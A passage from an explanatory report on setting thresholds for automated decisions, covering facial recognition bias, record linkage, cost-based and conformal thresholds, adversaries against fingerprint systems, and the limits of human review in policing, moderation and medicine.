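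The zeros in the top row also may not hold for the police database, which is over 100 times larger than the test database. If the software compares a photograph with each record separately, the overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to nearly 20% in the full database, though only a test at that size would show the actual rate.

False positives in these searches affect people whose photographs are already on file, since the software may wrongly return them as suspects. Who appears most often also depends on whose photographs the police submit. The laboratory calculated this effect at a threshold of 0.70, using searches for people who were not on file. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top candidates. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%. It concluded that the mix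 of searches can matter more than bias in the software. But Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in those figures, so their share of the top candidates would still be about nine times their share of the searches.

### What the police did about the threshold

The Home Office received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later. Forces had complained that they were losing investigative leads because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

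The drop in possible matches does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, even the largest step, from 0.70 to 0.90, lost only about 8 percentage points of true matches. Possible matches fell much more steeply in police searches, perhaps because many of the lost candidates were the wrong people. The laboratory also used mostly clear pictures, and true matches may score lower when the photograph comes from a security camera. To judge whether the old threshold was useful, the police would need to know how many leads at each threshold identified the right person.

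In comments that DESIblitz published, Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead for the database, defended the return to the old threshold as the best way to protect the public. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police's setting. The laboratory's table suggests that this setting is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large.

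Police must have a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at the candidates, and the Home Office requires other evidence before anyone acts on a match. This makes a low threshold easier to defend, provided the reviewers reject the wrong faces. If bans were automatic at the same threshold, nobody would check the matches first, and some groups would be wrongly banned more often than others because the software's error rates are unequal.

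The Home Office also bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's test, this algorithm found every true match and returned no false positives for any group across a wide range of thresholds. With that software, at least on clear photographs, the police could get useful leads while treating all groups equally.

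## How to set the thresholds for acting, reviewing and dismissing

A system with two thresholds can act on a case, pass it to a person or dismiss it. In the 1960s, statisticians worked out where to set these thresholds, because government offices had begun to merge large files by computer and needed to know which records described the same person.

### Fellegi and Sunter's rule

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, allowed three decisions about a pair of records. A "link" treats them as the same person, a "non-link" treats them as different people, and a "possible link" goes to a clerk. The computer first compares the records field by field and notes the result, such as "same surname, different year of birth". Each result has two probabilities:

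m = the probability of this result if the records belong to the same person

u = the probability of this result if they belong to different people

The likelihood ratio, m/u, measures how strongly the result favours a match. If two records of the same person agree on the surname 95% of the time, and both records have a surname that one person in 1,000 shares, the ratio is about 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950. For a surname ten times as common, it is about 95. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* credits the idea of giving rare values more weight to Howard Newcombe, who published it in 1959.

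If errors in different fields are independent, their ratios multiply. A different year of birth might occur in 2% of pairs from the same person and 98% of pairs from strangers, a ratio of about 0.02. Multiplying this by the rare surname's ratio of 950 gives 19. The pair still looks more like a match than not, but much less so than before.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links a pair if the ratio is above an upper threshold, dismisses it if the ratio is below a lower one, and otherwise leaves it to a clerk. The thresholds follow from two error limits that the user chooses: the share of unmatched pairs that the computer may link, and the share of matched pairs that it may dismiss. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule within the same limits leaves fewer pairs for clerks to review. The rule is optimal only in this sense, and the user still has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

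Lights-out processing is a special case of this theory. If the user tolerates enough errors, the two thresholds meet and the clerk has no pairs left to review. A fingerprint match score can replace m/u as long as a higher score always means a higher ratio.

Like any false positive rate, the limit on wrong links does not show how many links are correct. To find the probability p that a particular pair matches, one also needs the base rate:

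p ÷ (1 − p) = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × m/u

### Adding the costs

Thresholds can also be set by assigning a penalty to each mistake instead of fixing error limits. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that under this rule the classifier should abstain whenever the expected penalty for its best answer is higher than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 10 for a mistake and 1 for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

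For account bans, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose a wrongful ban costs 500, a missed violation 50 and a review 2, and let p be the probability that the account broke the rules. If reviewers never make mistakes, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ban without review | 500(1 − p) |
| Send to a reviewer | 2 |
| Dismiss | 50p |

Banning is cheaper than reviewing when 500(1 − p) < 2, which means p > 0.996. Dismissing is cheaper than reviewing when 50p < 2, or p < 0.04. The review band runs from 0.04 to 0.996. Without reviewers, the platform would ban whenever 500(1 − p) < 50p, or p > 0.909.

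A p of 0.996 means odds of 249 to 1. If one account in 1,000 breaks the rules, the evidence against an account needs a likelihood ratio of about 249,000 to reach those odds. In NIST's fingerprint test, where a third of the people searched were on file, a ratio of about 500 would be enough.

Now suppose reviewers wrongly ban 5% of the innocent accounts they see and wrongly clear 5% of the violators. The expected cost of a review becomes:

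2 + 0.05 × 500(1 − p) + 0.05 × 50p = 27 − 22.5p

The new limits are the points where this equals the cost of banning or dismissing:

500(1 − p) = 27 − 22.5p, so p = 473 ÷ 477.5 ≈ 0.991

50p = 27 − 22.5p, so p = 27 ÷ 72.5 ≈ 0.37

The review band shrinks from both sides, for different reasons. Near the bottom of the band, reviewers mostly see innocent people and ban some of them. Dismissing 1,000 accounts with p = 0.1 would miss 100 violators, at a cost of 5,000. Reviewing them would catch 95 of the violators but also ban 45 of the 900 innocent owners, for a total cost of 24,750.

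When scores are near the top of the range, review can prevent few wrongful bans. Among 1,000 accounts with p = 0.993, only seven are innocent, and banning all 1,000 costs 3,500. Reviewers would clear nearly all of the seven, but they would also clear about 50 violators. Including the cost of the reviews, the total would be about 4,660.

| Reviewers' error rate, both directions | Dismiss below | Ban without review above |
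|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.996 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.985 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.971 |

At an error rate of about 48%, the limits meet at 0.909 and review is no longer worthwhile for any account. The lower limit moves much further than the upper one because a wrongful ban is the worse mistake. Reviewers can bring the lower limit back down by banning only when they are quite sure. If they wrongly ban 1% of innocent owners and wrongly clear 9% of violators, the limits are about 0.14 and 0.987.

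According to this calculation, a platform with worse reviewers may ban more people without review. That makes sense only if the reviewers cannot improve, but a platform could train them better or give them more time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make as many mistakes on easy cases as on hard ones, which is unlikely.

All these limits depend on knowing p, which a classifier's score may not provide. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The upper limit is more sensitive to these errors. If only 98% of accounts with an estimated p of 0.996 are violators, 2% of the bans at that score are wrong, five times the 0.4% the platform expects.

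### When there are too few reviewers

If reviewers cannot handle the whole band, they should take the cases where a review saves the most. With perfect reviewers, a review saves the expected loss from the better automatic decision, minus 2 for the review itself. The saving is highest at p = 0.909, where banning and dismissing have the same expected loss. Reviewing a case at 0.5, where the classifier is least certain, saves only 23, the same as reviewing one at 0.95.

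A shortage of reviewers therefore works like a higher price for each review. If the price had to rise from 2 to 20 to fit the cases into the available time, the review band would narrow to between 0.4 and 0.96. One in 25 automatic bans at the new upper limit would be wrong. A platform that finds this unacceptable can keep the limit at 0.996 and let some cases wait, but violators may do more harm in the meantime.

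Who reviews a case also matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything. Assigning each case to the most accurate person would give this analyst every case, when the analyst should get only the hardest ones. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing methods of assigning cases, includes a baseline that orders cases by the model's confidence and assigns them to experts at random until the experts have no time left. Another predicts each expert's mistakes and picks the expert with the lowest expected loss.

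*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) presents a method that assigns all the cases together, accounting for unequal error costs and each analyst's workload. In fraud detection tests, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with the baselines. The nine analysts in each team were simulated, so the gain with real people could differ.

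### Warnings, temporary limits and bans

A platform can also choose a milder action. Suppose a warning costs an innocent person 5 and leaves 35 of the 50 units of harm that a violator would do. A temporary limit on posting costs an innocent person 40 and leaves 15, and a permanent ban costs 500 and leaves none. Moving from one action to the next stronger one is worthwhile when:

p ÷ (1 − p) > extra cost to an innocent person ÷ extra harm prevented

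The right-hand side is 5 ÷ 15 for a warning instead of nothing, so the platform should warn above p = 0.25. It is 35 ÷ 20 for a temporary limit instead of a warning, which gives a threshold of p = 0.64, and 460 ÷ 15 for a ban instead of a temporary limit, which gives a threshold of p = 0.97.

Without the milder actions, the platform would have banned people who scored above 0.909. With them, a ban needs stronger evidence because a temporary limit already prevents most of the harm. A platform that has compared banning only with doing nothing has therefore probably set its ban threshold too low.

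If reviewers were perfect and review cost 2, the milder actions would be unnecessary, since even a warning costs at least 5. With reviewers who err 5% of the time, a warning has the lowest cost between 0.25 and about 0.42, and review has the lowest cost from there up to 0.991. A temporary limit never has the lowest cost in this case, but it could still help stop harm while the account waits for a reviewer.

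### Costs that fall on different people

The calculation adds up losses that fall on different people. The account owner suffers the wrongful ban, other users suffer the missed violation, and the platform pays for the review. At p = 0.996, one wrongful ban counts as acceptable in exchange for saving 250 reviews, even though the platform keeps the savings and the person who loses the account gets nothing.

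Publishing the numbers is worthwhile because it lets other people dispute them, but it does not justify the exchange, even if every threshold implies one like it. The platform chose the figure of 500 itself. A person whose income depends on the account might choose 50,000, which would make the upper limit 0.99996.

The alternative is to cap wrongful actions and then reduce the other losses as far as the cap allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, and Fellegi and Sunter's error limits follow the same logic. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* notes that thresholds on the likelihood ratio are optimal under this approach, under minimising total loss, and under the minimax criterion, which guards against the worst case. People who object to adding up the losses can therefore rank cases the same way as those who accept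 it, and the two groups disagree only about where to put the threshold.

A cap needs a precise definition. A platform might promise to ban at most 0.1% of innocent people, or promise that at most 1% of its bans will be wrong. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the first promise allows 999 wrongful bans and the second only nine. The second promise is more useful to someone reading a ban notice, because it limits the chance that the notice is a mistake.

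For permanent bans, it seems better to cap wrongful bans and minimise costs within that cap than to minimise a single sum that combines wrongful bans with review costs. A cap stops a platform from using the rising cost of reviewers to justify more wrongful bans. Someone still has to judge whether 1% is the right cap.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A platform may exceed its cap if it tries several thresholds on a labelled sample and keeps the lowest one that passes. The sample may happen to contain unusually easy cases, and if the platform tries many thresholds, one may pass by luck.

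Conformal prediction avoids this by using ranks. The platform collects n cases that it knows to be innocent, scores them, and computes the following number for each new case:

q = (1 + number of innocent cases that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose four of 999 innocent cases score at least as high as the new case. Counting the new case itself, that makes five out of 1,000, so q = 0.005. If the new case is innocent, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, leaving aside ties. A platform that acts only when q is at most 0.01 will therefore act on no more than 1% of innocent cases on average. This holds even if the classifier is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will miss many violators.

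The smallest possible q is 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of innocent cases, so a cap of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 innocent cases and a cap of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would need a cap of one in 100,000 or stricter, and would have to be sure that all those cases really were innocent.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on phishing and spam emails. They set the threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1%. Three models scored the emails: BERT, a small model they had trained for the task, and two general language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

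| Model | False positives, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Bad emails caught, ordinary | Bad emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept all three models within the target, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the bad emails. When asked for a probability, it gave only ten different values, so making the threshold slightly stricter meant moving it to the next value and no longer catching any email in between. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave 105 different values, and the share of bad emails caught rose to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

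Bista and colleagues also used q to decide how to handle each email. Their system clears an email automatically if q is above 0.10, blocks it automatically if q is 0.005 or below, and sends it to an analyst or a specialist if q is in between. Even a block can be reversed. At most 0.5% of legitimate emails should be blocked automatically, but for a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, that still allows about 250 wrongful blocks a day.

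The guarantee does not limit the share of actions that are wrong. With BERT, when 2% of the emails were bad, about 22% of the flagged emails were legitimate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible samples of innocent cases. With 100 legitimate emails, the false positive rate averaged 0.6%, but some samples gave thresholds with rates above the 1% limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this control "in expectation" from control with high probability, which is stricter and typically needs more data. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method for high-probability control, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks one of the ranked scores as the threshold. To be 95% sure of a false positive rate below one in 1,000, a platform would need about 3,000 innocent cases instead of 999, because even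 a threshold at the highest of n innocent scores has a 0.999^n chance of being too low.

### Limiting the share of actions that are wrong

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss. *CORA* (2026) applies it to an AI agent that operates a phone. The agent carries out an action without asking if its risk score is below a threshold, and the user sets a budget for harm. *CORA* then chooses the highest threshold that satisfies:

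(harmful actions carried out in the test sample + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ budget

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next action is harmful. With 999 test actions and a budget of 1%, the agent is allowed to carry out at most nine harmful ones.

*CORA* says the result guarantees that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The formula guarantees less, because it divides by all the actions the agent proposed, including those it asked about. If the agent acts alone on only a tenth of its proposals, up to 10% of those actions could be harmful without exceeding the 1% limit.

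Selective classification provides guarantees about the actions the system actually takes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. If a wrongful ban counts as a loss of 1, the selective risk for automatic bans is the share of those bans that are wrong.

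Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise when the threshold rises. Suppose two of 100 bans are wrong. If a higher threshold removes 50 correct bans and neither of the wrong ones, the share of wrong bans goes from 2% to 4%. Ordinary conformal risk control relies on the loss never rising in this way. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved a guarantee that depends instead on how stable the threshold is. For a target error rate α, the system's decisions are correct with a probability of at least:

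1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

K is the number of places, at most, that the threshold can move in the ranking of cases by score when any one case is left out. E[K] is its average value. With α = 0.01, 1,000 cases and E[K] = 5, the guarantee is about 98% instead of 99%. K tends to be smaller when the classifier ranks cases well, so a better classifier tends to get a stronger guarantee.

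A platform that decides many cases together can use a method by Jin and Candès that limits the expected share of wrong selections in a batch. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method and several others, and notes that they can't simply be ranked from weak to strong because they control different quantities. A buyer therefore needs to know what each "99% guarantee" measures before comparing them.

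Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without leaving many cases undecided. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a model's error rate on all cases is μ and the target is α, the model must abstain on at least this share of them:

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

A model with a 24% error rate must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to reduce the error rate among its answers to 10%. Out of 1,000 cases, it gets 240 wrong. If it abstained on 156 cases and all of them were errors, 84 errors would remain among 844 answers, or about 10%. Real scores don't separate errors from correct answers perfectly, so the model has to abstain more often.

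### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees assume that the test cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would change nothing that matters statistically. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold with legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false positive rate was 2.1%, more than twice the promised maximum. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets where the model's error rate was above the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as results came in failed just as often. A separate monitor that was given every correct answer did better because it certified none of the 16.

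The test sample can also be unrepresentative from the start. The accounts a platform confirms as innocent are mostly ones it has cleared automatically, reviewed or heard about from their owners, and these may differ from the rest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes a related problem in fraud detection, where a bank that declines a purchase cannot find out whether it was fraudulent.

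People who want to avoid detection will change their behaviour too. Bista and colleagues note that an attacker who disguises phishing emails does not raise the false positive rate, because legitimate emails stay the same. A cap on that rate still protects innocent senders, but the system catches fewer attackers. Setting a threshold well therefore requires considering how attackers will respond to it.

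### An opponent who chooses poor fingerprints

Lawrence Wein, a management scientist at Stanford University, studied this problem with his doctoral student Manas Baveja. They started from a NIST test in which the US border system identified about 96% of the people on file. In testimony printed in the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Disrupting Terrorist Travel* (2006), Wein pointed out that this was an average, and that a terrorist organisation could send people whose fingerprints were naturally worn or who had damaged them with chemicals or sandpaper.

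In Wein and Baveja's model, from *Using Fingerprint Image Quality to Improve the Identification Performance*, the government first sets the thresholds, with a limit on the average time that inspectors spend on each legal visitor. The terrorist then chooses the image quality that gives the lowest chance of detection. The government therefore has to maximise this lowest detection rate, and raising the average detection rate does not help if the lowest stays the same.

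| Strategy | Chance of detecting the terrorist |
|---|---|
| Two fingers, same thresholds for everyone | 52.6% |
| Two fingers, thresholds that vary with image quality | 73.3% |
| More than two fingers for people with poor prints | 94.9% |

The second strategy needed only a small change to the software. Wein explained in American City & County's *Fingerprinting Under Fire* that the system would accept lower scores for poor images and offset the extra inspections by requiring slightly higher scores for good ones. This works because few visitors have poor prints, about 5% of the general public by Wein's estimate. For example, with an overall false positive rate of 0.31%, the system could allow a rate of 3% among that 5% if it cut the rate among everyone else to about 0.17%.

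More inspectors would have added at most about five percentage points to the 73%. Scanning more fingers helped much more, since ten poor prints carry roughly five times as much information as two. Dave Camp, who chaired the hearing, objected that anyone who can damage two fingers can damage ten. Wein accepted the point about deliberate damage but replied that a terrorist group could pick people with naturally poor prints, and that scanning ten fingers would still help to catch them.

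The exact percentages are uncertain. NIST scientists thought Wein's figures were, if anything, optimistic, because real watchlists contained worse images than the test data, and Wein agreed. The model also assumes that the terrorist knows how detection varies with image quality, though NIST had published the relevant data on its website.

In *An Effective Two-Finger, Two-Stage Biometric Strategy for the US-VISIT Program*, Baveja and Wein (2009) later looked for a way to keep the two-finger scanners. A first stage with thresholds that varied by print quality detected 77.1%. Adding a slower program that compared the texture of the prints raised this to at least 91.3%, close to the 93.7% they calculated for ten fingers. They had data on the texture program only for the poorest prints, and wanted a better measure of the uncertainty before recommending the strategy.

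When thresholds vary with image quality, people with worn fingers get more of the false matches. In the example above, an innocent traveller with poor prints would be about 18 times as likely to be falsely matched as one with good prints. Wein argued that image quality is an objective measure that does not explicitly consider age, gender, race or country of origin. But he also named a lifetime of scrubbing floors as a cause of worn fingers, so the rule would send manual workers to secondary inspection more often than office workers.

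Spammers can look for a classifier's weak spots in the same way, for instance by writing in a language it handles badly. If the platform lowers its threshold for that language, it will catch more spammers but also flag more honest people who write in it, so a reviewer should check the flagged accounts before the platform bans them.

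## What human reviewers add and where they fail

A platform that sends doubtful cases to a person relies on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Reviewers catch some, but their accuracy depends on who they are, how much time they have and what machine output they have already seen. Some of the clearest measurements of this accuracy come from tests of latent print examiners, because researchers can use prints whose source is known.

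### How accurate fingerprint examiners are

In 2022, 156 practising examiners took a test in which they judged pairs of prints. Each pair consisted of a latent print and a candidate from a search of the FBI's NGI system. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, explain that each examiner was assigned 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportion. The examiners gave 14,224 responses in all, and *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, reports the results:

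| Examiner's answer | Same finger (2,830 responses) | Different people (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print has no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Examiners wrongly identified someone in about one of every 500 non-matching pairs and excluded the right person in about one of every 24 matching pairs. In a third of the matching pairs, they neither identified nor excluded anyone. Being able to answer "inconclusive" probably helps keep wrong identifications rare. A moderator who must either ban an account or leave it alone does not have that option.

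The examiners made 23 wrong identifications, 13 of them by one participant, according to *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study*, a podcast episode about the research. That participant was wrong about roughly 16% of the non-matching pairs, compared with about 0.09% for the other 155 examiners. An agency that tracked only its average error rate might never notice such an examiner.

About 75 examiners judged each non-matching pair, yet no two wrongly declared the same pair a match. A second examiner working independently would therefore have caught nearly all of these errors. Wrong exclusions are harder to catch, since other examiners repeated 15% of them. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences between examiners to the implicit threshold each applies, so the result in a borderline case can depend on who examines it.

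However, the second examiner has to be independent. In 2004, the FBI searched its database for a print from a bag of detonators that Spanish police had found after the Madrid train bombings. An FBI examiner wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI reviewers and a court-appointed expert agreed, but they already knew of the first identification. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to another man.

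### How the candidate list sways examiners

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the candidate list, which starts with the highest score, affects examiners' decisions. They inserted 3,680 lists of 15 candidates into the normal casework of 23 latent print examiners. Some lists included the matching print, which they placed at or near the top or bottom.

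The matching print's position in the list of candidates affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they identified the wrong person, that person was more often near the top of the list, even when the right person was further down. The match scores made no difference.

Examiners can reasonably consider the order of the candidates, since most true matches come first. This becomes a problem when an agency presents the examiner's conclusion as independent confirmation of the search. If the candidate's top ranking helped persuade the examiner, the agency has counted the same evidence twice.

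### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

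When the "AI" made wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The experiment had no consequences for patients, and the "AI" made far more mistakes than real products do. Rarer mistakes might do less damage in total, but they would also give radiologists less reason to be suspicious.

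A machine's failure to flag something can also mislead reviewers. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without AI prompts. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect. Automation bias also occurs outside medicine. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with AI recommendations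 beside the names.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This shows that a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone, though the trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little.

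### When the thing to find is rare

Reviewers miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using artificial images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

OSAC warns that examiners may develop "task disinterest" when fingerprint searches seldom succeed, and advises agencies to consider this when they set thresholds for automatic processing. If an agency reduces its lower threshold to catch more true matches, examiners must review many more unlikely candidates and may overlook some matches they would have found before.

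For account bans, the rare case is sometimes the innocent one. Suppose 99 of every 100 accounts just below the threshold for an automatic ban break the rules. A moderator who approves every ban there is right 99% of the time and has little reason to expect the next owner to be innocent. A cost calculation should therefore use reviewers' error rates from the part of the review band where they will work.

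### People who repeat the machine's evidence

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. *The New York Times* reported that June that the state police had run a face recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, which returned his driving licence photo. Detectives then showed a line-up containing the photo to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

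Several people handled the match before the arrest, but none of them added independent evidence. The software had returned Williams's photo because it resembled the face in the video, so anyone who compared the two was likely to pick him as well, whether or not he was guilty. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have tested the match. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one with no independent evidence in between.

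### Reviews too brief to count

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out treatments that did not fit Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report and said the procedure sped up payment for routine claims.

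At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor signed each denial, but the software in effect made the decisions. A doctor who signs in 1.2 seconds can hardly correct a mistake visible only in the patient's file, whether or not the signature legally counts as human involvement.

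### How a score directed radiologists' attention

A score can also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

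*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table combines these with the detection rates that Sánchez gives from an earlier analysis of the same trial. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

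| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The 12% difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. The software both assigned the readers and marked suspicious areas, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from each.

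Sánchez suggests that automation bias did not spoil the result because a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is untested. If it is right, moderators should do better with a flagged message, which they can read, than with a risk score for a whole account, which gives them nothing to inspect.

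The score was less useful for the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past examinations. The version from the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but its figure for interval cancers was almost the same.

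A human still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so replacing two readers with one could at most halve the number of readings. Larger savings require the software to clear some women without a human reader, as a fingerprint system does when it returns an automatic "no match". Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports a trial in which software cleared the low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The workload fell by more than 60% and the detection rate rose by more than 15%, but recalls for further examination rose by around 14%.

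*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. The study's proposed triage could have cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, this would mean about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women. A trial that England launched in November 2026 should provide more evidence on AI-aided screening. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

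### What a review needs in order to change outcomes

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the machine's. Latent print examiners who miss a true match tend to have spent less time on the comparison and looked at fewer areas of the prints. This does not prove that more time would have helped, but a daily quota that leaves only seconds per case rules out careful review. Before it promises human review, a platform can estimate the time per case by dividing its moderators' working hours by the expected number of cases.

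The reviewer also needs evidence that did not go into the score. For an account ban, this could be the messages before and after the flagged one, or an explanation from the account's owner. Moderators who see only the sentence that the classifier flagged have no additional evidence, like the contractor who watched the same video as the software.

Reviewers must have the authority to overrule the machine in practice as well as on paper. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. If a moderator has to justify only the decisions that contradict the classifier, always agreeing with it is safest. A platform could require reasons for both kinds of decision, at least in a random sample. Sánchez proposes tracking how often people overrule the system, but a low rate can mean either that the machine is accurate or that nobody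 is really checking. Adding some cases with known answers to the queue would help distinguish the two.

Reviewers rarely learn from experience alone which of their decisions were wrong. US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, cited by Sánchez, the model had missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the overall pattern. For fingerprints, OSAC recommends regular checks of random samples to measure the accuracy of examiners "individually and collectively". Such checks could expose an examiner like the one who made 13 of the 23 wrong identifications, and give other examiners a chance to learn from their mistakes.

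### Hiding the score from the reviewer

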